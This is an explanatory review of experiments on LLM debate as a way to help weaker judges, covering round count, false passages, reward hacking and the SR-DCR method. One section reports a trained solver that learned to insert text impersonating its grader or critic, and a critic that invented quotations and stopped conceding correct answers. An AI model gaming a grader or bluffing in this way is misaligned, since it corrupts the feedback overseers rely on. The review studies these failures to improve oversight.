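| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judging prompt, so the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The small differences in the last two rows are within the noise. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The rate of these approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

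Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In all five pairings, the debaters' model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a gain. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would have been enough on its own. Those pairings also had some of the weakest models, so general ability could account for part of the difference in results.

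*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers' plain-language account of the experiment, gives an example of each outcome. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's code accepted totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the code. The critic pointed out that the total must be at least 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

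In the other example, the code gave a wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic identified the problem. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks, but in the row for zero it described a special case that didn't exist in the code. It then confidently dismissed the critic's objection. A judge that fails to check can evidently reject a true claim as easily as it accepts a false one, so poor checking alone doesn't explain a drift towards the passage. The passage's defender must also sound more convincing than the critic.

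Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing them made no measurable difference to the scores, and the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. The other two pairings showed no gain in either format. This is evidence against a general tendency for extra argument, or its length alone, to sway judges. But it may not apply to the round-count experiment, because a critic there would be arguing about a fact that no one in the debate can work out or test.

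The checking rates also cast doubt on the idea that judges check less as debates get longer. In both pairings where debate failed, checking fell sharply when a critic entered but was higher in the full debate than after the critic's opening alone. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 16% after the opening and 31% in the full debate, and for Qwen3-4B it was 25% and 53%. The samples were small, with roughly twenty transcripts for each type of verdict, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, an opponent's arrival seems to reduce checking, and later rounds may restore some of it. Zhou and colleagues' judges faced an opponent of the passage from the first round.

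Those judges were also unlikely to meet the first of the two conditions. The same model played every part, so a debater had no general advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues' account would therefore give little reason to expect these debates to help.

Even a diligent judge might come to favour the passage if it checked only that the defender quoted it accurately. The judge can easily confirm that the passage gives the year as 1966, but this check succeeds whether the passage is true or false. So the more of the defender's quotations the judge verifies, the more reliable the defender will seem. To catch the error, the judge must compare the passage with what it remembers about the village.

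To test whether the judge checks quotations less in longer debates, an experimenter could change one quotation in the defender's final message so that it no longer matched the passage, then ask the judge to list any inaccurate quotations. If the judge caught most of these changes after one round but few after five, that would suggest checking declines. The judge may also miss a misquotation simply because it has more text to search, so the control would be a one-round debate padded to the length of the five-round debate.

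### Why small errors may be harder to catch

The drift did the most damage when the error in the passage was small. Quoted evidence could produce this pattern because a small error leaves the opposing debater with less to say. Iran held a national census in 1956 and then every ten years until 2006. If a passage says 1986, the debater defending the remembered answer can't object that there was no census that year, and can only appeal to its memory of one village. If the passage says 1906, the debater can point out that Iran had not yet held a national census, and if it says 2106, that the date is in the future. Larger errors give the debater arguments that don't depend on remembering the exact fact, and it can develop them in later rounds.

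A judge that had stopped checking would also miss small errors first. Even a judge that is only summarising the debate can easily see that a census can't have happened in 2106, but to doubt 1986 it has to recall something about Lukhi. Judges are less stable in other tasks too when the options are closely matched. Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency roughly tripled when judges compared answers of similar quality instead of answers from models of very different ability, although two answers of similar quality are not quite the same as two nearby dates.

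The one-round results fit the first of these explanations better. After one round, the judges seem to have distrusted passages in general, regardless of the error's size, so there is little sign of careful checking that later rounds could have weakened. The difference between small and large errors appeared as the debaters argued, as one would expect if the opponent's arguments worked only when it could point to something definite. Concessions could produce the same pattern, though, since a debater would probably accept 1986 more readily than 2106.

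Changing the passages could help distinguish between the explanations. The experimenter could put a small error in a passage but leave in one true detail that rules out the false answer. For example, if the census year is altered to 1986, the passage could still say that settlers founded the village in 1990. The debater defending the remembered answer would then also have evidence to quote. If that debater had been losing for lack of evidence, the judge should now reject most of these passages, even after five rounds. If the judge has stopped checking, the detail should make little difference, just as the critic's correct objection made no difference to gpt-oss-20B.

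## What other experiments found about round count

Researchers have also varied the length of debates about stories, mathematics problems and unsafe chatbot replies. These experiments did not give the judge a passage that contradicted its memory, so they can't confirm or refute the drift that Zhou and colleagues found, but they show whether later rounds tend to help a judge without such a conflict.

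### When only the debaters can read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and a question about it. Each debater argued for one of two answers before a judge that couldn't see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. In the main experiments, which used three rounds, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without debate, the figures were 48% and 60%.

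In a further test, Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one most likely to persuade. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Consultancy results improved with more rounds, possibly because the judge could keep asking questions and became less inclined to believe the consultant. The researchers still used three rounds elsewhere, because debaters need a second round to criticise each other and a third to answer the criticism.

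In Zhou and colleagues' debates, GPT-3.5's accuracy on correct passages rose steeply with more rounds, so a weak judge doesn't always get worse as a debate gets longer. GPT-3.5 had the passage in those debates, and later arguments could direct it back to the sentence that settled the question. In the story debates, it had only the debaters' quotations, and each round added more claims it couldn't check.

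Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as rounds continue. But in another of their analyses, GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate arguments in each round and gave the wrong side a lower chance of winning as the debate went on. Both could be true, since GPT-4-Turbo's performance as a judge held steady over more rounds while GPT-3.5's declined.

The debater with the right answer may also waste its later turns. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct debater used evidence poorly. Often it never quoted a sentence in the story that proved its point. Some debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds, which added no new evidence.

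### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Khan and colleagues' debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge could read everything relevant but was a weaker model than the debaters. Kenton also led a 2024 study of debates without hidden evidence, and its results were more mixed than Khan and colleagues'.

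In the new experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking, where a model in training learns to exploit its grader's mistakes instead of getting more answers right. This can happen in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model grades the answers.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained to play two roles. As Alice, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised that solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. It gave eight separate votes on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward *r* was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received 1 − *r*.

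The experiment compared three formats. In format A, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Format AB added Bob's critique, and ABA added a reply from Alice. ABA therefore has one more turn than AB, not a full extra round. A separate training run rewarded Alice for matching the answer key, to estimate what a perfect judge could achieve. In the other runs, the answer key served only to measure results.

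Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge approved, FP is the number of wrong answers it approved, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejected, and FN is the number of right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that approves right and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0, however lenient it is.

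Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its MCC is about 0.53. If Alice then learns to make wrong answers more convincing and the judge approves 24 of them, its accuracy falls to 69%, but its MCC falls much further, to about 0.14.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the MCC took much longer to fall, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

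On problems kept out of training, Alice's peak accuracy was 72.63% without Bob, 74.74% with Bob and 77.30% with rewards from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the performance gap. That is only about two percentage points, and the top of the range comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the gain, because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They put more weight on the fact that accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so it matters that further training does little damage.

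Alice's reply helped only when the judge was very weak. To weaken the judge, the experimenters turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's MCC held up best under ABA, less well under AB and worst under A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Under ABA with the weakened judge, Alice became nearly as accurate as under AB with the standard judge. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage for ABA, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference.

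It isn't clear how the reply helped. In front of the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. The reply gave Alice a chance to expose these bluffs, but Alice also used it to make accusations and write in capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics. The reply also let Alice speak last, whereas Bob speaks last in AB, so part of the benefit may come from speaking order. Adding a final turn for Bob would help separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of having a reply.

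All of these debates limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier runs without limits, Bob's critiques became much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in GPT-4-Turbo and capped arguments at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the critic. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

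Telling Bob to be honest didn't solve the problem. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and Bob often did early in training but rarely conceded by the end, because conceding earned no reward. Zhou and colleagues' debaters had no such training. Training them to win could make either side better at exploiting the judge, which might change the effect of round count.

### A large first step and small later ones

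In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judge takes part in the debate. It scores two answers to a question, a critic attacks the scores, and the judge keeps or revises them. This repeats for up to three rounds, and the judge's last scores decide the verdict.

Ma and colleagues tested four biases. Position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, verbosity bias favours longer answers, and bandwagon bias favours whichever answer the prompt describes as popular. What they call chain-of-thought bias is a change in verdict when the judge works through the task itself before comparing the answers. For each bias they changed the prompt accordingly, for example by swapping the order of the answers, and measured

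consistency = unchanged verdicts / all verdicts.

Across nine pairings of judge and critic and two datasets, consistency fell by about 8 percentage points in the first round (95% interval 6.6 to 10.0) and then barely changed. For example, before debating a copy of itself, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict after a swap in 82.1% of cases. This fell to 71.5% after one round and was 71.7% after three. Consistency showed a statistically significant recovery only for the bandwagon bias, of about half a percentage point in the third round.

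Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as an increase in bias, but it could also mean the judge became less stable. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. A judge that sometimes gives way to a critic at random will contradict itself more often when the prompt changes, even if it has no greater preference for long or popular answers. The drop would show a stronger bias only if the changed verdicts leaned in the direction of that bias.

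The results also depended on the critic. When Ma and colleagues used one that was insensitive to the order of the answers, position consistency rose slightly with each round. With GPT-4o mini as judge, it rose on one dataset from 79.3% before any debate to 81.7% after one round and 83.1% after three. Llama 3.3 70B also improved from round to round, but on the other dataset it reached only 78.8%, below its score of 82.3% before the debate.

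The sharp fall in the first round resembles a result from Zhou and colleagues, whose judges did much worse on correct passages after one round of debate than when they read the passages without a debate. Those judges later recovered, but Ma and colleagues' main results show no such recovery. One possible reason is that a judge with a passage can return to a text that states an answer, which a judge comparing two chatbot replies often lacks.

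The first round can also bring most of the benefit. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used debate to decide whether a chatbot had given a harmful reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. A critic pointed out possible violations, a defender challenged the critic's claims, and a judge decided. The small open-weight model Qwen3-14B played all three roles. All three could read the reply and had the same list of five safety issues to consider.

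The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with human reviewers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), and what each verdict cost. The benchmark contains 11,100 labelled replies.

| Maximum rounds | κ | Cost per verdict (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.047 |

About three quarters of the improvement came in the first round. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after round three to noise and accumulated errors. But κ fell by only 0.011, about a fifteenth of the earlier rise, and the figures have no margins of error, so the decline could be due to chance. Debates could end early if the two sides agreed or began to repeat themselves. The last two rounds added little to the cost, which suggests that many of the "five-round" debates ended before the fifth round.

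Debate can evidently help even when one model plays every role. Qwen3-14B judged the replies better after reading arguments for both sides, even though the same model wrote those arguments and the judge could already see the text they discussed. It still did slightly worse than GPT-4o judging alone (κ = 0.759).

### Why consensus debate may gain nothing on average

Longer consensus debates often fail to improve accuracy. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy of a language model assigns a weight α to every possible answer. If answer 1 is correct, the copy's belief in the correct answer is

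p = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K),

and it gives that answer with probability p. In each round it reads n answers, normally including its own last one, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

The theorem requires a form of symmetry: the copies whose answers it reads must, on average, have the same belief in the correct answer as it does. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this condition. Then

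E[p after the round | weights before the round] = p.

The proof is short. Let S be the copy's total weight, so that the correct answer has weight Sp. Of the n answers it reads, np will be correct on average. The total weight always rises to S + n, so the expected new belief is

(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

For example, suppose a copy has a total weight of 5, with 3 on the correct answer, so p is 0.6. If three of the five answers it reads are correct, its belief stays at 6/10. If all five are correct it rises to 8/10, and if only one is correct it falls to 4/10. The rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. This process is known as Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. The expected proportion of each colour stays constant, even though the actual proportion can change a great deal.

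In Choi and colleagues' model, belief in the true answer is a martingale, meaning it stays the same on average, because the other copies answer from the same beliefs and add no new information about the question. This is a stronger claim than the martingale rule for a Bayesian judge, whose belief in the true answer can rise on average when good evidence arrives. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the judge's belief that a guilty defendant is guilty rises from 30% to 50%.

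Their experiments broadly fit the model. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated questions from seven benchmarks, and their average individual accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. A flat average doesn't prove that the copies update by counting, since corrections and new errors could balance for other reasons. The accuracy of the group's majority vote fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. A vote on the copies' first answers, without debate, was right 76.9% of the time.

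A group can get worse while its members don't, because voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of copies and ρ the correlation between their answers. With five copies and a correlation of 0.5, the group is worth only about 1.7 independent voters. Copies that keep reading the same discussion tend to give increasingly similar answers.

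### What breaks the symmetry

Debate can do better than this if right answers influence the copies more than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first showed this with a rule that no real system could use, under which a copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate in the same comparison. They then used the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. Having copies keep an answer that matched the majority raised five-round accuracy to 75.2%, and having them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time raised it to 75.8%. Both results were still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without a debate.

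A copy may also evaluate the arguments it reads instead of just counting answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* calls this private critique and adds it to the model as extra weight that a copy assigns after reading. The expected belief then becomes

E[p after the round] = p + δ / (S + C),

where C is the total weight added in the round. The term δ is the extra weight that critique is expected to give the right answer, beyond what it would give by following the copy's existing belief. If δ is positive, belief in the right answer rises. If critique favours wrong answers, δ is negative and belief in the right answer falls.

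Even a helpful critique has less effect in later rounds, because S grows by C each round. With δ at 0.2, S starting at 10 and C at 6, the first round raises the belief by 1.25 percentage points and the fifth by only 0.5. If δ stays constant, the total gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the copies' answers become more alike and voting helps less, so group accuracy can rise for a round or two and then fall. Liu, Chen and colleagues improved models' results in consensus debates on mathematics by training the models to choose between their own conflicting solutions.

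In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke the symmetry by having each copy give its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, so that the others could give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. The models needed training to report their confidence accurately and to use other copies' scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7% with ordinary five-round debate, 90.8% with a simple vote and 91.0% with confidence-weighted debate.

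They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, by generating ten and choosing the five that differed most from one another. This raised the chance that at least one of Qwen's starting answers was right from 79% to 91%. The later rounds remained just as neutral. The proof that this method helps assumes that more variety in the starting answers never makes success less likely. That assumption could fail on easy questions, where choosing for variety replaces repeated right answers with wrong ones. Combining both methods raised the mathematics score to 93.2%. The combination beat a simple vote on every test with both models, though the smallest gains were 0.2 percentage points.

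This mathematics doesn't apply directly to a judge. The theorem treats each answer as a sample of what its author believes, but debaters with assigned sides would give the same answers whatever they believed. Their average belief needn't match the judge's either. The judge also reads arguments and quotations, which the mathematical model reduces to a count of answers. Finally, the judge decides alone instead of joining a vote.

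Applying the counting rule to a judged debate does give one useful result. Suppose a judge believes the passage with probability q and adds 1 to the weight of each debater's answer per round. Its new belief is

(Sq + 1) / (S + 2),

which is always closer to one half than q was. More rounds would make the judge less certain but would never carry it past 50%, so its verdict wouldn't change. Sonnet's judge did reverse many of its verdicts as debates got longer. Counting the debaters' answers can't explain that, so the judge must have responded to something else in the debate or the passage.

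### When extra rounds have helped

The experiments differ in who has the evidence, how capable the judge is and even what counts as a round.

| Experiment | Who can see the evidence | Judge | Trained debaters? | Unit of length | Effect of greater length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Everyone, but the passage may be false | Same model as debaters | No | One turn each after initial answers | Judges accepted more correct passages and usually more false ones |
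| Khan and colleagues | Debaters only | Several models, some weaker than debaters | No, but each submitted the best of 16 drafts | Both write at once | Best after one or two rounds; GPT-3.5 then declined |
| Kenton and colleagues | Everyone | Weaker than trained debaters | Yes | Single turns: solution, critique, reply | Reply helped only with a weakened judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | Everyone | Weaker than debaters | No | Critic's opening, then rebuttals | Rebuttals made no measurable difference |
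| Ma and colleagues | Everyone | Takes part in the debate | No | Critique, then revised verdict | Consistency fell in round one, then stayed low |
| Lin and colleagues | Everyone | Same model as debaters | No | Critic and defender argue | Agreement with people peaked at round three |
| Choi and colleagues | Everyone | None; majority vote | No | All copies read and revise | Group accuracy usually fell after round two |

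The clearest gains came from turns that let a participant respond to something for the first time. In the safety debates, most of the improvement came when a critic and a defender first argued over the reply. Alice's reply to Bob helped only when the judge was too weak to recognize Bob's bluffs unaided. Consultancy improved with more rounds when the judge could ask another question in each one.

The extra turn also has to contain something the judge can use. Khan and colleagues' correct debaters often repeated old quotations, and longer debates didn't make the judges more accurate. Long turns can do harm even when there are few of them, as Kenton and colleagues found before they limited Bob's critiques.

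Going from one round to three in Zhou and colleagues' debates fits this pattern when the passage is right, but the defender of a false passage gets the same chance to reply. A judge can check Bob's invented quotations against Alice's solution, and can check the solution by doing the mathematics. But it can check the census year in Lukhi only against its own memory.

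## Ways to keep a judge from leaning too far either way

Changing the number of rounds mostly reduces one error while increasing another. Judges often stick with a wrong memory after a short debate and accept more false passages after a long one. Zhou and colleagues proposed Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability (SR-DCR) to reduce both errors. The method hides the passage from one debater and checks how confident the model is in its memory.

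### How SR-DCR picks an answer

The model first answers the question twice, once from memory and once after reading the passage. Two copies of it then debate whether the passage is reliable. The defender has the passage and argues that it is coherent and helpful. The critic is given only the question, so it learns what the passage says only from the defender's messages. It supports the remembered answer and argues that the passage is misleading or fabricated. After both make opening statements, the critic speaks first in each round and the defender replies.

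The debate lasts six rounds. In each round, a judge reads the transcript so far and rules the passage "reasonable" or "unreasonable". As described, this judge sees only the transcript, whereas the judge in the ordinary judged debates also had the passage.

The second part of the method is a confidence score for the remembered answer. For an answer of L tokens to a question q, the score is

Conf = exp[(1/L) · Σ log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)],

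where p is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. (The published formula leaves out the exponential, but an average of log-probabilities is never above zero, so it could not reach the paper's threshold of 0.90.) An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 would score 0.91 and just pass, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.75.

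For Anthropic's models, the score is the share of the 16 sampled answers that match the first one. At the same threshold, at least 15 of the 16 must match, because 14 would give only 0.875.

The table shows every branch of the decision rule for the question about Lukhi. In one case, a false passage gives 1966 and the model's answer from memory, 2006, is correct. In the other, a correct passage gives 2006 and the model's answer from memory, 1996, is wrong.

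| Judge's ruling | Confidence in memory | Answer used | False passage, correct memory | Correct passage, wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Any | From the passage | 1966 (wrong) | 2006 (right) |
| Unreasonable | 0.90 or more | From memory | 2006 (right) | 1996 (wrong) |
| Unreasonable | Below 0.90 | None | Abstains | Abstains |

### Two weaknesses in the design

The rule uses the confidence score only after the judge rejects the passage. If the judge accepts the false passage about Lukhi, the system answers 1966 even when the model is 99% confident that the answer is 2006. The confidence check therefore can't correct a judge that accepts a false passage, which is the error that longer debates make more common.

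After a rejection, the check can only replace a remembered answer with an abstention. That may be valuable in a medical system, where giving no answer can be safer than recommending the wrong dose. But if an abstention counts as a wrong answer, the check cannot raise accuracy, so any gain must come from the debate.

Accepting a false passage doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the "passage" answer is whatever the model said after reading the passage. That answer may be right if the model rejected an absurd claim in the passage. GPT-4o often did this when the errors were largest, answering 61.7% of those questions correctly without a debate.

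The other weakness is in how the paper defines the final verdict, which is the earliest ruling that stays the same until the end. Suppose the judge's rulings are unreasonable, reasonable, unreasonable, reasonable, reasonable, reasonable. The final verdict is the fourth ruling, but nobody can know that until the sixth, which by definition is the same. The rule therefore can't end a debate early, and the system would give the same answers if the judge ruled only once, after the last round.

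### How SR-DCR compares with the other methods

The table gives accuracy over all 600 questions. Besides the methods already described, it includes Self-Ask, in which a model writes a clarifying question, answers it, and then answers the original question.

| Model | Few-shot | Self-Ask | Criticism and revision | Judged debate, 1 / 3 / 5 rounds | Consensus debate | SR-DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
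| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 30.3 / 48.7 / 53.7 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 64.3 | 57.0 | 63.7 / 70.8 / 70.7 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 41.0 / 58.2 / 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 / 64.3 / 62.0 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 46.2 / 60.3 / 59.5 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

SR-DCR had the highest score for four models, but with Sonnet it came behind consensus debate, Self-Ask and even few-shot prompting. Sonnet's problem was with correct passages, where SR-DCR scored 91.0% and every method except the one-round judged debate scored at least 95%. (Sonnet's published overall score is also slightly off, since its two halves average 69.5%.)

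With 600 questions, the difference between two overall scores has a margin of error of about five points, assuming the scores are independent. SR-DCR's lead over the next best method is larger than that only for Haiku. Haiku's accuracy on false passages was 49.9% with SR-DCR, 29.7% with consensus debate and 16.3% without a debate.

The method also helped where the drift towards the passage had been worst. At offset 20, where the errors were smallest, Sonnet scored 33.3% with SR-DCR and 3.3% after five rounds of judged debate. Six rounds of argument, with the passage's defender speaking last, evidently don't have to end in near-total acceptance of false passages. But a single round of judged debate still protected GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama better against false passages than SR-DCR did. The paper credits SR-DCR with Sonnet's best score on false passages, 47.9%, but the one-round debate scored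 50.3%.

It isn't clear which part of SR-DCR produced the gains. They may have come from hiding the passage from the critic, hiding it from the judge, or asking the judge whether the passage is reliable instead of which answer wins. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these changes separately or vary the number of rounds. They write that SR-DCR outperforms "confidence-only baselines", but none of the methods in their comparison relies on confidence alone.

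### Questions that seem to be missing from the scores

Each offset group had 60 questions, so every score should be a whole number of sixtieths, but several SR-DCR scores aren't. GPT-4o's 47.46% at offset 20 can't come from 60 questions, but it matches 28 out of 59. Haiku's five scores fit 30/54, 24/58, 31/58, 26/55 and 29/56, which would mean at least 19 of its 300 questions are missing. Sonnet and Llama also have scores that don't fit 60 questions. A few of the other methods' scores don't fit either, but those look more like rounding or copying errors.

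The missing questions may be abstentions, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often SR-DCR abstained or how they scored abstentions. If they left them out, SR-DCR had an advantage over methods that had to answer every question. GPT-3.5's scores count against the inference, because they all fit 60 questions even though the model's poor memory should have given it many reasons to abstain. GPT-3.5 may have been overconfident, or the missing items may be failed runs or unreadable outputs.

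Counting the missing questions as wrong would change the results only modestly. On false passages, Haiku would fall from 49.9% to 46.7% and GPT-4o from 54.5% to 53.0%, but both would still lead overall. Llama's lead over Self-Ask would shrink to one question out of 600. These are the smallest corrections that fit the scores. The true ones could be larger, because GPT-4o's 55.00% at offset 100, for example, could be 33 out of 60 or 22 out of 40.

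### Confidence without a debate

A simpler remedy is to skip the debate and use memory whenever the model is confident in it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, tested this rule along with several others. Their aim was "situated faithfulness", meaning that a model should answer correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. They measured it as

SF = (accuracy with correct passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2,

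which is how Zhou and colleagues arrive at most of their overall scores.

Under the confidence rule, the model answers from memory if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise gives the passage's answer. A second method lets the model choose, using a prompt that includes a warning that the passage may be wrong. The question comes before the passage in this prompt because pilot tests suggested that this order makes models rely more on their own knowledge. The table compares both methods with a prompt that simply supplies the passage. The last column is an average over six datasets, including ClashEval.

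| Model | Method | ClashEval, correct passages | ClashEval, false passages | SF on ClashEval | SF on all six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Passage supplied | 84.7 | 24.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| | Confidence rule | 61.6 | 40.6 | 51.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Passage supplied | 85.3 | 12.0 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| | Confidence rule | 64.6 | 20.6 | 42.6 | 66.9 |
| | Warning in the prompt | 89.3 | 25.3 | 57.3 | 68.9 |
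| Llama 3 8B | Passage supplied | 88.0 | 10.7 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| | Confidence rule | 68.0 | 21.3 | 44.7 | 58.7 |
| | Warning in the prompt | 79.0 | 15.7 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Across the six datasets, the confidence rule raised GPT-4o's average by 20 points. On ClashEval it lowered the average, because the gain on false passages was smaller than the loss on correct ones. GPT-4o could answer only 39% of the ClashEval questions from memory, compared with 63% to 91% on the other datasets. When a model is often wrong but confident, the rule discards many correct passages, as the one-round judges did.

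This makes SR-DCR's rule of ignoring confidence until the judge has rejected a passage look better. The rule leaves accepted false passages uncorrected, but it also stops a confident wrong memory from overriding a correct passage that the judge has accepted. Whether it is better to consult confidence earlier depends on how often the model's confident memories are right.

The warning in the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, and it improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy on both kinds of passage. It worked less well for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues give an example that used a version of the prompt with an instruction to reason aloud. The question was which city had Richard Daley as its mayor for 21 years, and the false passage gave the answer as Philadelphia. Llama correctly recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but didn't conclude that the answer was Chicago. It added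 that it had no information about his terms in any other city, and answered Philadelphia.

They then trained Llama on pairs of its own arguments, one explaining why the true answer was right and the other defending a falsehood after the experimenters had lied about which source was correct. Training the model to prefer the first kind raised its average across six datasets to 62.4%, from 53.5% for the same reasoning method without training. On ClashEval, however, it averaged 49.8%, hardly better than when it was simply given the passage, because better reasoning about two sources can't make up for not knowing the answer.

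### One model arguing every side

Li and colleagues built Debate-of-Thoughts, in which a single model plays the supporter, critic and judge of each candidate answer. The method mainly guards against accepting false passages. The critic has to answer the supporter with evidence from another document or from memory, not just a denial, so the debate always includes a remembered fact when it contradicts a passage.

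The critic seems to be the most important part. Li and colleagues removed one component at a time from a trained version of Qwen3-8B, which averaged 82.4% across five tests. The average fell to 71.7% without any debate and to 69.4% with a supporter but no critic, so one-sided argument may be worse than none. In one case, the version without a critic accepted a fabricated document because nothing prompted it to check the document against the facts.

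The judge's scoring rules could still favour the passage, because a high score for evidence requires direct quotations from the supplied text. That text contains nothing to quote in support of a remembered answer. If the remembered answer scores 0.2 for evidence and the false passage's answer scores 0.9, the remembered answer wins only if its combined score for logic and source reliability is more than 0.7 higher. Quotation may give the passage's defender the same advantage in an ordinary debate.

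When Qwen3-14B had only false passages, the internal debate nevertheless brought its accuracy nearly back to its level from memory on two datasets. On questions adapted from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it scored 53.7% with the debate and 56.2% with no passage. The method's main results come from an easier situation, in which the model received a true and a false passage together. The untrained version helped there too, raising accuracy on the other adapted dataset, MuSiQue, from 80.5% to 89.2%.

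Debate-of-Thoughts also answers "uncertain" if every candidate scores below 0.6. The three scores can add up to 3, so the threshold presumably applies to their average. This decision depends on the support for every answer, whereas SR-DCR abstains only after rejecting the passage. In one example, all the documents named male actors for a female role and the model's memory didn't contain the right name either, so the scores were low and it answered "uncertain".

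The internal debate is short. On MuSiQue, the untrained version of the method averaged 294 tokens per question, slightly fewer than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the trained version averaged 133. A single message in the judged debates could be as long as 300 tokens.

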